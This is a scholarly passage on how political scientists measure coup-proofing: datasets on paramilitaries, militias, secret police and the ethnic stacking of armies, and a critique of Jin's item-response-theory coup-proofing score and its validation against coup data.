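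Böhmelt and Clayton's statistical results for 1981 to 2007 support the distinction between paramilitary forces and militias. States with more administrative capacity were more likely to build paramilitary forces, while civil conflict made militias more likely. States that already had paramilitary forces were also more likely to have militias, but having militias did not make paramilitary forces more likely. Böhmelt and Clayton found little evidence for their expectation that politically unstable regimes would turn to militias.

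Over the whole period, 69 states had neither paramilitary forces nor militias to any real extent, and 89 had built some paramilitary structure. Of those 89, 46 also had militias. Only five states had militias without much investment in paramilitary forces, so about 51 had militias at some point. If a researcher adds every militia to a country's counterbalancing score, many of those states will appear to be protecting themselves from their armies when they were actually fighting rebels.

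Some rulers raise militias because they fear a coup, as happened with Mali's popular militia. *Guardians of the Regime* (Mehrl, Pfander and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies which found that a higher coup risk makes governments more likely to form pro-government militias. Leaving out all militias would therefore also be a mistake. The best available compromise is to keep the groups that are linked to the ruler and help protect him, and to check their location in the notes on each group.

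### Secret police

Secret police affect coups differently from a guard with tanks because they can discover a plot while the plotters are still recruiting and watch the officers who might lead it. East Germany's Stasi, for instance, monitored the army and the ordinary police for disloyal members. But the sources used for headcounts cover such agencies poorly. Mehrl and Choulis (2023), in *Secret Police Organizations and State Repression*, found that *The Military Balance* describes only a few, all in former communist states and for a limited number of years. The State Security Forces dataset covers intelligence services and secret police in 22 states, but most of these are intelligence services like the American FBI.

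Mehrl and Choulis therefore collected their own data on non-democracies from 1950 to 2018. An agency counts as secret police only if it meets five criteria:

- It targets political opponents and dissidents.
- It answers directly to the authoritarian leadership, with no other security agency in control of it.
- Its members and operations are secret.
- It works inside the country and specialises in political intelligence and surveillance.
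- It uses violent methods such as arbitrary arrest, torture, indefinite detention and disappearances.

The Soviet KGB meets all five criteria. The GRU, Soviet military intelligence, does not, because it belonged to the armed forces and concentrated on foreign intelligence. The FBI under J. Edgar Hoover ran an intrusive surveillance programme but did not use torture, disappearances or indefinite detention. Mehrl and Choulis date an agency from the year it took on secret police work, which may be long after it was founded. Greece's military police, for example, existed before the government used them for political repression.

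Mehrl and Choulis record only whether a country had at least one secret police agency in a given year, because reliable figures for staff and informants are rare. This is reasonable, since an agency that wants to frighten people must let them know it exists, which makes its existence easier to establish than its size. The data still depend mainly on English-language research, which may have given more attention to Europe and the Americas than to other regions. Mehrl and Choulis found secret police in every major region and take this as a sign that there are no clear geographical gaps, but the pattern would look much the same if they had missed some agencies in each region.

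Secret police existed in 31 per cent of the authoritarian country-years that Mehrl and colleagues break down by regime type (1,566 of 5,031). The share was 47 per cent in single-party regimes and between 24 and 27 per cent in military regimes, monarchies and regimes built around one person. Mehrl and colleagues add that secret police were very common only in the dictatorships of Europe and Central Asia.

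In a 2025 study, they used the same data to examine when rulers create secret police. In 120 autocracies between 1951 and 2018, they identified 31 new agencies in 29 countries, with two each in Iran and Cuba. They started with 44 measures of a country's situation and used LASSO, a method that drops the weakest predictors from a statistical model by penalising it for relying on many. They also ran a different selection method for comparison. Every version kept measures of protest, movements opposed to the system, armed disputes with other states, wealth, military spending, the concentration of power in the ruler's hands and successful coups in neighbouring countries.

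Domestic coup attempts and the existence of counterweights dropped out of every version of the model. Taken at face value, this suggests that rulers create secret police mainly against threats from outside the regime, and that having a guard makes them neither more nor less likely to do so. But 31 cases are very few for 44 measures, and a real effect can easily drop out of such a model. The result is a reason to keep secret police separate from counterweights when measuring coup-proofing, but it does not show that fear of a coup plays no part in the creation of secret police.

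Mehrl and Choulis also combined their data with De Bruin's count of counterweights. Secret police were associated with more torture, killing and other physical abuse in countries with two or more counterweights, but there was no statistically significant difference in countries with one or none. Mehrl and Choulis suggest that secret police repress more when they have to compete with other forces for money and influence. Researchers can study this interaction only because the two datasets record the agencies separately.

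### How the sources disagree about Libya

Studies differ on whether Muammar Gaddafi, who ruled Libya until 2011, had several kinds of protection or only one. Böhmelt and Clayton place Libya among the five states that relied on militias between 1981 and 2007 and did not invest much in paramilitary forces. Mehrl and Choulis, drawing on earlier research, write that Libya's ruler used counterbalancing paramilitaries against protesters during the Arab Spring. Carey and Mitchell class Libya's Revolutionary Committees as a militia whose members shared an ideology.

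The difference could partly reflect change over time, since Böhmelt and Clayton's data end four years before the uprising, but differences in classification are at least as likely to explain it. Böhmelt and Clayton take their paramilitary data from *The Military Balance*, so any unit that its editors listed as part of the army does not count as paramilitary, even if its real job was to protect Gaddafi from other soldiers. His Revolutionary Committees appear only in a source that covers militias.

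A researcher measuring how well Gaddafi had protected himself could therefore find published support for recording either no paramilitary counterweight in 2007 or at least one. Running the analysis with both codings would show whether the conclusion depends on the choice. If it does, the researcher will have to look at the individual units, their commanders and their bases.

### Years and countries that are missing

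| Dataset | What it records | Years | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Security Forces (De Bruin) | 375 state forces | 1960–2010 | 110 |
| Pro-Government Militias 2.1 (Carey and Mitchell) | Over 500 militias | 1981–2014 | All, but Lebanon only from 2008 and Somalia only from 2012 |
| Secret police (Mehrl and Choulis) | Whether at least one agency existed | 1950–2018 | Non-democracies only |

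The State Security Forces dataset ends in 2010, so it misses the uprisings of 2011 and rulers' responses to them. For 2021 alone, De Bruin listed coup attempts in Mali, Niger, Guinea, Chad, Sudan and Myanmar. A researcher who includes these attempts in a study has to update the count of counterweights by hand or assume that it has not changed since 2010.

That assumption would be badly wrong for Sudan. After 2010 its government formed the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary organisation that grew out of the Janjaweed, an informal militia in a distant region. By 2019 the force was in Khartoum, where it massacred peaceful protesters. The militia data stop in 2014, so they too miss most of this change. The Pro-Government Militias project has been working on an extension to 2020.

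Three newer datasets fill other gaps, but none replaces a yearly worldwide list of forces with their commanders and locations. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and colleagues (2026), in *Security force disloyalty in nonviolent and violent campaigns, 1970–2013*, record disloyalty among security forces facing opposition campaigns. Their data help show whether soldiers obey, which lists of forces leave out, but they also end in 2013. Brailey (2024) compiled data for an Oxford thesis on why developing states turn to armed groups outside the state. Reiter and two co-authors, who published a book on state violence in Latin America in 2026, offer data on that region's security forces.

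Coverage of long-standing democracies is also uneven. De Bruin planned in 2016 to cover 151 countries but eventually published data on 110. The militia database covers democracies and includes notes on the United Kingdom and the United States. Mehrl and Choulis deliberately excluded long-standing democracies by collecting data only for countries that scored +5 or below on the Polity scale, which runs from -10 (most autocratic) to +10 (most democratic). If an elected president creates a political police force while the country scores +7, the agency will not appear in their data until the score falls to +5 or below. The data are therefore of little use for spotting the early stages of such a decline.

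De Bruin's book on counterbalancing focuses on traditional military coups and on countries where norms against coups are weaker than in the United States. After Donald Trump's efforts to remain in power, she wrote that she might have been more explicit about how counterbalancing works in places like the United States today. Doing so would require comparable data on established democracies' many police and security forces, most of which exist for reasons unrelated to coups.

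Security Force Monitor's *Download data from WhoWasInCommand.com* offers spreadsheets on the police, military and other security forces of the countries that the organisation has studied. They include the chain of command, the areas where units operate, and the officers who held each post over time. A researcher could use them to find out whom a unit near the capital answered to in a particular year and who commanded it.

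## Measuring the ethnic make-up of armies

In many countries, officers obey partly because the ruler chose them from his own ethnic group. A list of units, commanders and bases does not capture this, because it shows only whom each officer answers to. *Unpacking “Stacking”* treats such ethnic stacking as over-representation, so measuring it requires comparing a group's share of the army with its share of the population. Governments that stack their armies seldom publish the group's share of the army.

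### Why rulers recruit from their own group

An officer from the ruler's ethnic group may lose his post, or his life, if a ruler from another group takes over, so he has reason to defend even a ruler he dislikes. When Idi Amin seized power in Uganda in 1971, Acholi and Langi soldiers made up roughly three quarters of the army. Over the following months and years he massacred them and filled the ranks with his fellow Kakua, Nubians and rebels from southern Sudan.

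A shared background can also make officers easier to watch. If the ruler's relatives know an officer's family, they may hear of his grievances early, and the ruler can reward or punish the whole family for his conduct. Stacking also keeps weapons and training away from groups that the ruler expects to rebel.

Rulers usually cannot observe soldiers' loyalty, so they guess it from ethnic identity. Johnson (2013), in *Constructing Security*, gives two reasons. Rulers assume that members of groups shut out of government resent them, and they doubt that soldiers will fight a neighbouring state run by their own ethnic group. A soldier with only a grievance may refuse orders or desert, while one with ties to the enemy may also change sides. Johnson therefore expects rulers to recruit least from groups with both a grievance and ties to the enemy. Some experiments support the worry about obedience.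 In follow-ups to Stanley Milgram's studies, in which an experimenter ordered participants to hurt a stranger, participants tended to be less willing to obey if the supposed victim shared their ethnicity.

In Iraq, ethnicity predicted the loyalty of some soldiers but not others. During the Kurdish rebellion of 1960 to 1975, one of the army's five infantry divisions, made up largely of Kurds, defected to the rebels. In the war with Iran in the 1980s, Iraq's leaders feared that Shi'a soldiers would side with a Shi'a state, but most Shi'a civilians stayed loyal and Shi'a soldiers fought well. Sunnis were the favoured group, but Saddam Hussein purged Sunni as well as Shi'a generals when he feared a coup inspired by Iran.

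### Inferring the army from the government

Johnson wanted to test his theory across many countries but found no comparable data on recruitment. After Nigeria's civil war, the army blocked information about ethnicity and ordered soldiers to shorten the first names on their uniforms to initials, because a first name can reveal religion or ethnic group. The Indian army's application forms included a column for religion, so officials could presumably calculate the totals, but the army guarded the figures closely.

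Governments mostly publish figures on the ethnic make-up of their armies to demonstrate affirmative action or ethnic balance. The more lopsided an army is, the less likely its government is to publish the figures. A researcher who averages the published figures will conclude that armies are more balanced than they are.

Many researchers have relied instead on the Ethnic Power Relations data, which rank each group's access to national government on a scale from discrimination to monopoly. Rainer and Trebbi (2012), in *New Tools for the Analysis of Political Power in Africa*, point out that these rankings rest on experts' assessments, and they count cabinet posts to get a firmer measure. But cabinet posts still do not show which ethnic groups command an army's brigades.

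Inferring the ethnic make-up of the officer corps from political inclusion gives the wrong result for Iraq. By 1953, most officers above the rank of brigadier were Sunnis, although the Ethnic Power Relations data count Shi'a Arabs as politically included from 1946 to 1958. The Ottomans had staffed the army with Sunnis, and the British favoured Sunnis after a Shi'a revolt against British rule. Between 1958 and 1963, Shi'a cadets made up 20 per cent of military academy graduates, about a third of their share of the population.

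The same data code Iraq's Kurds as politically excluded throughout. They made up 17 per cent of the population and just under 10 per cent of the graduates, so, as Johnson notes, they were better represented for their numbers than the Shi'a. A ranking based only on political data would have wrongly placed the Shi'a above the Kurds. Johnson attributes the low Shi'a figure to a long delay between political change and recruitment. This is plausible, because a new government can replace its ministers in a day, but officers who entered the academy under the old one may serve for another thirty years.

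The inference also fails in the later period. The data class the Shi'a as excluded from 1964 to 2002, but their place in the army changed considerably in those years. Iraq quadrupled its active forces during the war with Iran, inducting many Shi'a recruits. Poor battlefield results then pushed Saddam to promote on merit, and several Shi'a officers reached high rank, though none commanded a branch of the armed forces. After the war he returned to ethnic recruitment, and just before the 2003 invasion only 13 per cent of officers were Shi'a.

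Johnson's theory accounts for this rise and fall by the need for soldiers. He measures external threat as

home manpower / (home manpower + rivals' manpower)

A country with 100,000 soldiers whose rivals have 300,000 scores 0.25, and any score below 0.5 means the rivals have more soldiers. Iraq was outnumbered for most of the period and came close to matching its rivals only with its huge wartime expansion. Johnson expects an outnumbered ruler to recruit from groups he distrusts once he has run out of people he trusts, and to dismiss those recruits first when the danger passes. An army can therefore become less stacked without its ruler trusting anyone more.

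### Separate codes for officers and soldiers

Johnson and Thurber (2020), in *The Security-Force Ethnicity (SFE) Project*, supplied the missing data for one region, the Middle East, from 1946 to 2013. They rated how far each ethnic group took part in the officer corps and, separately, in the rank and file, based on a large review of case studies and histories.

The ratings are ordinal, meaning that they rank groups from lower to higher participation without fixing the distance between ranks, because the sources do not allow more precise measurement. By 2013 Johnson had found more than 60 academic studies of ethnicity in the military, covering 28 countries, but nearly half concerned Lebanon, Israel, South Africa, India or the United States. The studies also differed in whom they counted. One covered everyone a defence ministry employed, including civilians, while another covered only the top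 of the officer corps. Researchers could not turn this material into comparable percentages, but they can often tell from it whether a group had few officers or many.

However, an ordinal scale can hide large changes. On a scale with three steps (under-represented, proportional and over-represented), a group with 60 per cent of the population would stay on the lowest step if its share of officers rose from 13 to 30 per cent. A change like the one in wartime Iraq might not register, although it would matter a great deal to a ruler who feared his officers.

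Coding officers separately from ordinary soldiers is a clear improvement over using a single code for the whole army. After the war with Iran, Iraq kept conscripting Shi'a men but limited their share of officer posts, so a single code would have been wrong about either the officers or the soldiers. The distinction matters because high-ranking officers are most likely to lead coups, while governments also depend on ordinary soldiers to carry out repression.

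Johnson and Thurber used the data to examine how the ethnic composition of armies relates to coups and repression. They concluded that researchers should distinguish a group's representation in the military from its inclusion in other state institutions, as Iraq's history also suggests. Because the data cover only one region and armies change slowly, they are better suited to establishing that distinction than to estimating how much ethnic stacking protects rulers worldwide.

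The codes could also help test whether stacking prevents defection. Researchers could match them with the cases of disloyalty that Dahl and colleagues collected to see whether disloyalty is more common in armies whose soldiers come from groups that are scarce among the officers.

### Which African leaders stack, and how long they last

Kristen Harkness, a political scientist at the University of St Andrews, built the corresponding data for Africa. Her Ethnic Stacking in Africa Dataset (Harkness 2022) covers every African country, including North Africa and the island states, from independence to 2018. It has information on 95.7 per cent of leaders and 98.3 per cent of country-years. Harkness focuses on leaders and what they did to the security forces, whereas Johnson and Thurber rate the position of each ethnic group.

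The dataset records whether leaders stacked only the highest ranks, the whole officer corps, or the army down to ordinary soldiers. It also records whether they created paramilitary units from their own group that they personally controlled, which may serve as counterweights. According to the University of St Andrews' *Ethnic stacking keeps dictators in power* (2021), 32.1 per cent of African leaders stacked their security institutions, and almost none did so in the more consolidated electoral democracies. Harkness found large differences in how long leaders ruled. The categories in the table overlap, since a leader who stacked the highest ranks may also have favoured one clan.

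| What the leader did | Average time in power |
|---|---|
| Did not stack | 71.5 months |
| Stacked only the regular military | 111.2 months |
| Created and controlled paramilitary units from his own group | 147.7 months |
| Stacked only the highest ranks | 132.1 months |
| Stacked the whole officer corps | 111.1 months |
| Stacked down to the rank and file | 97.0 months |
| Used divisions within his ethnic group | 186.1 months |

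These averages do not show how many months stacking added to a leader's time in power. Elected presidents in democracies rarely stack and often leave office because of term limits or lost elections, which lowers the average for leaders who did not stack. Time in power also affects who has the chance to stack. Suppose ten rulers all plan to stack their armies, a process that takes three years. Rivals remove five after one year, and the other five last ten years. Rulers who did not stack would then average 12 months in power and those who did would average 120, even if stacking had no effect.

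Harkness takes the difference between limited and thorough stacking as a sign that stacking protects leaders best when they use it minimally. In Africa Defense Forum's *Ethnic stacking fuels coups* (2020), she explained that building an ethnic army probably provokes resistance from officers of other groups and destabilises the government, at least in the short term. A ruler who stacks only the top posts gives fewer officers a reason to resist. But rulers in the greatest danger may also stack furthest down the ranks, in which case the danger, rather than the stacking, would explain their shorter rule.

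### When a new leader inherits an ethnic army

Harkness (2016), in *The ethnic army and the state*, observed that early cross-national studies found little consistent evidence of a link between ethnicity and coups. Her own research focuses on the moments when a leader tries to change the ethnic balance of the officer corps, or when officers expect him to.

Harkness (2018), in *Statistical Tests*, found nearly four times as many coup attempts where leaders started to build an ethnic army out of a diverse one. She drew on archives in Africa, Europe and the United States as well as published histories. Officers who stand to lose their careers still command their units, so they have both the motive and the means to attempt a coup.

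Ethnic stacking can also lead to a coup attempt when power passes to someone from a different group. Suppose a president fills the officer corps with his own group and then loses an election to a rival from another. The officers, who owe their posts to their ethnicity, expect the new president to replace them with his own supporters. They are strongest before he starts doing so, so they have a reason to move against him early. Harkness found that the risk of a coup attempt rose from under 25 per cent to 66 per cent when the new leader's ethnicity did not match that of the army he inherited. For changes of leader through elections, Africa Defense Forum reports a rise from under 20 per cent to almost 90 per cent.

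Both increases are very large and fit the mechanism well. The exact percentages are less certain because few African countries have had an ethnic army and then a transfer of power to another group, so coding a handful of cases differently could change them substantially.

Given these results, researchers need to record whether the army's ethnic bias matches that of the leadership, not only whether the army is stacked. An officer corps that protects one president can threaten his successor even if no officer changes post. In *The Ethnic Politics of Coup Avoidance*, Lindemann argues from a comparison of Zambia and Uganda that countries are most likely to avoid coups if government and army share the same ethnic bias or if both are balanced. Zambia had no coups. Uganda had four under Milton Obote and the Uganda National Liberation Front, but none under Amin or Yoweri Museveni.

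Lindemann's count for Amin includes only successful coups. Amin faced at least seven coup attempts before Tanzania overthrew him. His army matched him ethnically and these attempts failed, but officers still made them. The Ugandan evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than "no coups" suggests.

### Who decides which groups count

Coding the ethnic make-up of an army starts with a list of ethnic groups. The Ethnic Power Relations data include a group if at least one political actor represents it nationally or if the state systematically discriminates against it in politics. Odlová and Mehrl (2026) used this list in *The Ethnic Groups Military Recruitment Data* to study which groups governments exempted or barred from conscription. They found 24 such groups in 13 of the 99 countries that used conscription between 1946 and 2010. They found five more cases in which the exempt group was not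 on the list because the Ethnic Power Relations data did not treat it as politically relevant. Singapore is missing from the list, although scholars have studied its government's doubts about Malay soldiers.

How broadly ethnic groups are defined matters as much as which groups are counted. An army that looks balanced between broad groups may be heavily stacked towards one branch of a group. One database may list a broad group where another lists its branches. *Linking Ethnic Data from Africa*, by Müller-Crepon, Pengl and Bormann, aims to connect more than 8,100 ethnic categories from eleven databases, using a tree of related languages to decide which categories belong together.

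The choice of ethnic categories affects how much coup-proofing a measure detects. Syria's Alawites are mostly Arabs, so a coder who sorted officers only into Arabs and Kurds would have missed the best-known case of ethnic stacking in the Middle East, the favoring of Alawites in the army. In Iraq, a code for Sunni Arabs would have captured the bias against the Shi'a, but not Saddam's preference for men from Tikrit or his rule that officers must belong to the Baath Party. That rule may have excluded many Shi'a and Kurds indirectly, since hostility to Baathist ideology was common in both groups.

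Harkness's data deal with part of this problem. Among African leaders who stacked their armies, 89 per cent used their broad ethnic group, 39.6 per cent a regional identity, and 15.1 per cent a subgroup of their ethnic group, with some using more than one. Stacking by subgroup is the hardest to detect with broad ethnic categories, yet the leaders who did it stayed in power longest. A study that misses these leaders will probably understate how long rulers who stack their armies stay in power.

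An army can also be divided in several ways at once. According to *Today they are going to kill us*, Nigerian officers between 1957 and 1966 were divided by ethnicity, region, and education and training. A regional quota system, which its supporters presented as inclusive, lowered professional standards and caused resentment among rival groups. Coding officers by ethnicity would miss the resentment between those who had entered by different routes.

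Researchers also have to decide how to code a group when their sources have no information about it. Odlová and Mehrl code every group in a conscripting country as conscripted unless they find explicit evidence to the contrary. If they find an exemption but cannot date it, they apply it to the whole period. They document these choices, but a government that quietly keeps a group out of the army will still appear in the data to treat it equally. They also consulted Harkness's data and Johnson and Thurber's early in their coding, so agreement between the three datasets is not independent confirmation.

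One alternative is to trace individual officers. Staniland's *Pakistan Military Project* has a file on each officer in its dataset of the Pakistan Army's command elite, including its corps commanders and the Inter-Services Intelligence agency. The quality of the information varies dramatically between officers, and Staniland warns of "extensive missing data". Compiling these files is slow even for one country, but users can see which officers' records have gaps, whereas a single rating for a whole ethnic group doesn't show how many officers it is based on.

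## Combining the signs into one score

Most rulers take several precautions at once, so a measure of one practice will rank some of them wrongly. A ruler who relies on purges scores low on a count of armed forces, and one who relies on a guard drawn from every ethnic group scores low on a rating of ethnic stacking. Belkin and Schofer added two indicators together, which gives both the same weight even if one is more informative.

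Jin, a political scientist at the Korea Military Academy, instead treats coup-proofing as a latent variable, one that researchers cannot observe directly and must estimate from several visible signs. Jin uses item response theory, which estimates a government's coup-proofing from these signs much as a teacher infers a pupil's ability from correct exam answers. Some signs distinguish between governments better than others, just as some questions better separate strong pupils from weak ones.

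He defines the quantity as how far a regime has reduced the military's capacity to carry out a coup and given it more to lose by attempting one. He avoids the term "coup-proofing effort" because it would imply a particular reason why rulers take precautions, and scholars disagree about those reasons.

Jin's sample leaves out countries that were democracies throughout 1965 to 2005, and gaps in the data limit it to about 60 per cent of the non-democracies in that period. The country list in his *Online Appendix for Coup-Proofing* omits Thailand, Libya and Gabon, although Gabon's failed coup of 2019 is his main example of how interior ministry forces can protect a ruler.

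### The sixteen signs

Each sign is a yes-or-no question about one country in one year. Eight concern security forces, six concern civilians in the cabinet, one concerns purges and one concerns military spending.

| Sign | When Jin codes it as 1 |
|---|---|
| Military counterweight | More than one unit outside the regular chain of command is stationed within 60 miles of the capital |
| Independent command | More than one unit reports to the regime through a body separate from the regular military's |
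| Presidential guard, secret police, militarised police, interior troops, militia, border guard (six signs) | At least one force of that type exists |
| Ministers of defence, interior, justice and foreign affairs (four signs) | A civilian holds the post |
| Other security posts, other non-security posts (two signs) | Civilians hold them |
| Purge | At least one purge of military officers takes place that year |
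| Spending cut | Military spending is below the average of the previous three years, and no interstate war has ended in the last three years |

The force data come from De Bruin's State Security Forces dataset. If Jin applied "more than one" literally, a ruler protected only by a single presidential guard in the capital gets no credit for a counterweight.

The cabinet signs use Peter White's data on military officers in government, described in *Crises and Crisis Generations* (White 2016). His coders went through the *Europa World Year Book*, which lists national governments, for every country from 1964 to 2008. They counted a minister as an officer if the name appeared with a military rank that was not marked as retired. A second coder repeated 100 country-years and agreed with the original coding in about 92 per cent of cases on whether officers held security posts, and in about 93 per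 cent on non-security posts.

Two of White's rules affect what the signs mean. White counts retired officers as civilians because the yearbook marks retired ranks inconsistently. A general who leaves the army but stays on as interior minister therefore becomes a civilian in the data, though he may keep his friends and influence in the army. White also leaves out posts held by the ruler, to measure the role of the military as an institution, so a ruling general who is also defence minister is not counted as an officer in the cabinet. In Bangladesh in 1976 and 1977, this rule left no security ministers to count.

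A newer source could extend the cabinet signs beyond 2008. *Number of people with military titles in cabinet ministers*, an entry in the University of Gothenburg's QoG data catalogue, describes a count from the WhoGov dataset, last updated in August 2025. WhoGov's compilers took the titles from a directory of foreign governments without checking them further. They advise caution because some countries use military titles consistently and others do not.

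For purges, Jin uses political scientist Jun Koga Sudduth's Military Purges in Dictatorships data. They cover people with access to armed force, whereas the older Banks archive also counts purges of civilian elites. A year is scored 1 whether the ruler dismisses one general or hundreds. The score returns to 0 the following year if he dismisses nobody, even though the officers he removed are still gone. A guard, by contrast, counts in every year it exists.

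The spending sign has a similar problem with size. Jin argues that a substantial cut would deprive plotters of resources, but his rule sets no minimum. It counts a cut when a country spends 100 for three years and then 99. It doesn't count one when a country spends 60, 100 and 140 and then 110, because 110 is above the three-year average, although the army has just lost more than a fifth of its budget. Excluding the years after interstate wars removes one cause of cuts unrelated to coup-proofing, but recessions and the end of civil wars can also lead to cuts.

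### How the model works

The model gives the probability that a sign is present in a particular country and year:

Pr(sign present) = exp[a(θ + b)] / (1 + exp[a(θ + b)])

Here θ (theta) is the extent of the country's coup-proofing in that year, which Jin wants to estimate. Each sign has its own a and b. The value b is the sign's easiness. The probability is one half at θ = -b, so a sign with a high b is common even in regimes with little coup-proofing. The value a is the sign's discrimination, or how sharply the probability rises as θ passes -b.

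For an imaginary sign with a = 2 and b = -1, the expression in the brackets is 2 × (0 - 1) = -2 for a regime at θ = 0, which gives a probability of 0.12. For a regime at θ = 1.5, it is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which gives 0.73. With a = 0.5 and the same b, the probabilities would be 0.38 and 0.56, so the sign would separate the two regimes much less clearly.

Jin has to work in the other direction, from signs to θ, and each sign's discrimination, a, acts as its weight. Suppose a researcher thinks a country is equally likely to be at 0 or at 1.5, and then learns that the sign is present. With a = 2, the chance that the country is at 1.5 rises from 50 per cent to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.12), or 86 per cent. With a = 0.5, it rises only to 60 per cent.

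The real model estimates all the values of a, b and θ together using Bayesian statistics, which combine a starting assumption about each unknown with the evidence. Jin assumes that the values of θ cluster around 0 and that every a is positive. Without the second assumption, the scale could run backwards, because reversing the signs of both a and (θ + b) leaves every probability unchanged. The model produces a range of plausible values of θ for each country-year, and Jin uses the mean as the score. The scores run from -1.79 to 1.89 and average almost exactly zero.

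As on Belkin and Schofer's index, a score of zero means close to average for the sample. The model also treats each year separately, so two country-years with the same sixteen answers get the same score, even if one ruler's guard is new and the other's is decades old.

### Which signs count most

Among the eight signs on security forces, the counterweight and the independent command have the highest discrimination and the lowest easiness. Jin concludes that these two signs are hard to set up but good at identifying heavily coup-proofed regimes. This supports De Bruin's emphasis on command and location over the type of force.

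Presidential guards and secret police are also difficult signs, whereas militarised police exist even where coup-proofing is low. In Jin's appendix, easiness is about 1 for militarised police, about -1.5 for a presidential guard and about -2 for secret police. A presidential guard therefore becomes more likely than not at a θ of about 1.5, and secret police at about 2, which is above the highest score in the sample.

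By this estimate, the probability of secret police is below 50% in all 2,947 country-years. Mehrl and Choulis, however, found them in nearly a third of authoritarian country-years, and De Bruin's dataset, which Jin uses, records few of them. The model does not distinguish signs that a dataset seldom records from signs that rulers find difficult, so the low easiness of secret police is weak evidence about how hard they are to set up.

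Surprisingly, having a civilian interior minister or civilians in non-security posts distinguishes levels of coup-proofing better than having a civilian defence minister. Having civilian ministers of justice and foreign affairs also distinguishes them well, although Jin notes that these signs are so common that they separate low from moderate coup-proofing but not moderate from high. He suggests that the interior ministry matters as much as the defence ministry because its forces are close to domestic plots and can reach them quickly.

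That may be true, but the model cannot show this, because it sets the weights without using any information about coups. It gives high weight to signs that tend to appear together. When a junta hands over to an elected government, for example, officers may leave the justice, foreign affairs and health ministries in the same month. The signs for these ministries can then get large weights simply because they record the same event.

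As a check, Jin re-estimated the model without the signs for foreign affairs, justice and other non-security posts. The discrimination of a civilian interior minister and of civilians in the remaining security posts then fell below that of a civilian defence minister. The interior ministry's apparent importance therefore depended on which other cabinet posts were in the model.

### Monarchies at the top, military regimes at the bottom

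Among the four kinds of authoritarian regime Jin compared, monarchies had the highest average score, followed by single-party regimes, regimes built around one person, and military regimes. The monarchies' average is based on only 232 country-years, equivalent to fewer than six countries observed for the whole period.

He sees the low ranking of military regimes as consistent with the conventional view that soldiers in power do little to weaken their own army. But six of the sixteen signs concern whether civilians hold cabinet posts, and a government of officers will lack many of these almost by definition. A junta will therefore score lower than a civilian dictatorship with identical guards, police and militias, even if its leader fears rival generals just as much and has surrounded the capital with his own troops.

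Jin anticipates part of this objection, noting that several military rulers in Africa gradually replaced officers with civilians to make a coup less likely, so the signs can vary within military regimes. White's figures also show that the cabinet signs do not just identify military regimes. Serving officers held at least one non-security post in 22.5 per cent of the country-years he coded, and in most years they did so in about twice as many states as the standard regime data class as military. These points only partly answer the objection. Jin does not report a ranking based only on the signs on security forces, which would be the most direct test.

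White's research raises a different doubt about the cabinet signs. He argues that officers often leave government because a war or serious crisis has convinced them that politics makes them worse soldiers. In his data, they withdraw partly soon after the crisis and more clearly 16 to 25 years later, when the junior officers of that time have become generals. He attributes the Chinese army's departure from high office in the 1980s partly to officers shaped by the Korean War. In Jin's model, such a withdrawal raises the coup-proofing score even though no ruler forced it. Jin allows for this by using the term "extent" rather than "effort", but readers could still mistake the rise for a ruler's decision.

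Pakistan's score, for example, was far higher under the civilian leaders Zulfikar Ali Bhutto and Benazir Bhutto than under the generals Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq and Pervez Musharraf. After her party won the 1988 election, Benazir Bhutto removed military personnel from the intelligence agency and the cabinet. She and her successor Nawaz Sharif often had to compromise with the army during the 1990s, but Jin's estimates show them tightening their control.

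Pakistan's generals took power by overthrowing civilian governments, Zia in 1977 and Musharraf in 1999, even though those governments had high scores. The coup-proofing behind the scores may even have helped provoke the army. The scores then fell because the coup leaders were running the country. Mexico's score was fairly low and steady for most of the period, except under Presidents Carlos Salinas and Vicente Fox. Jin links this to the long dominance of the Institutional Revolutionary Party, under which relations with the army were stable. The score is therefore a misleading measure of safety from coups in both countries.

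### Comparison with civilian control and personal power

Jin compared his score with two other latent variables to show that it measures something distinct. The first, by the political scientist Michael Kenwick, measures civilian control, meaning the military's subordination to civilian leaders in all areas of policy. *Self-reinforcing civilian control* (Kenwick 2020) estimates it for all countries from 1945 to 2010. Kenwick argues that civilian institutions alone are not enough to secure this control, because officers need time to develop a shared norm of obedience and to learn that civilian rule can survive a challenge from them.

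The two measures therefore treat time differently. If a country keeps the same civilian institutions for thirty years, Kenwick's theory implies that control grows stronger, while Jin's score stays the same as long as the sixteen answers do.

Jin's coup-proofing score has a correlation of 0.54 with Kenwick's civilian control score, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. He interprets this as a sign that they measure related but different concepts. In Guatemala, the coup-proofing score fluctuated between 1970 and 1982 while civilian control was fairly stable. After 1990, civilian control fell steeply while coup-proofing hardly changed. The fall is puzzling because, by Jin's own account, civilians governed from 1986 and the army's influence lasted until the civil war ended in 1996. He leaves explaining it to later research.

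Much of the correlation between the full score and civilian control comes from civilians running ordinary cabinet ministries. When Jin dropped the three non-security signs, the correlation fell from 0.54 to 0.32, and the variation shared by the two measures (the square of the correlation) fell from 29 per cent to 10 per cent.

The other comparison is with Jennifer Gandhi and Jane Lawrence Sumner's measure of how far a dictator has concentrated power in his own hands. The correlation is only 0.09, and Jin concludes that the concepts are completely different. But the correlation is low partly because he had already left out signs such as relatives in positions of power, which he considered evidence of personal power rather than coup-proofing. Quinlivan, by contrast, counted reliance on family as coup-proofing.

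### Whether higher scores go with fewer coups

Jin's last test uses Powell and Thyne's list of coups. He argues that a valid measure should show fewer attempts and fewer successful coups where coup-proofing is higher, and he finds both in his regressions. In a logit model, which estimates how the odds of an event change, the coefficient for the score is -0.43 for attempts and -0.44 for successful coups. A one-point higher score is therefore associated with about 35 per cent lower odds of either. If a country has a 5 per cent chance of an attempt in a given year, a score one point higher corresponds to a chance of about 3.3 per cent.

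The results are weaker after he adjusts for democracy and income per head. The coefficient for attempts is -0.39 and still statistically significant, but the coefficient for successful coups is -0.26 and not clearly different from zero. When he also compares each country only with itself over time, the coefficient for successful coups becomes positive, though still not clearly different from zero. The gap between -0.39 and -0.26 is small relative to their margins of error, so the results for attempts and successes differ less than their statistical significance suggests. But democracy overlaps with the cabinet signs, so part of the original link with successful coups probably reflected the type of regime.

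The test also cannot show whether coup-proofing defeats coups that have begun, because Jin calculates the chance of a successful coup across all country-years, including those without an attempt. Suppose that 100 country-years with low scores have six attempts, of which three succeed, and 100 with high scores have four, of which two succeed. The high-scoring group has a third fewer successful coups, but half the attempts succeed in both groups. To separate deterrence from resistance, a researcher has to calculate the success rate among attempts alone.

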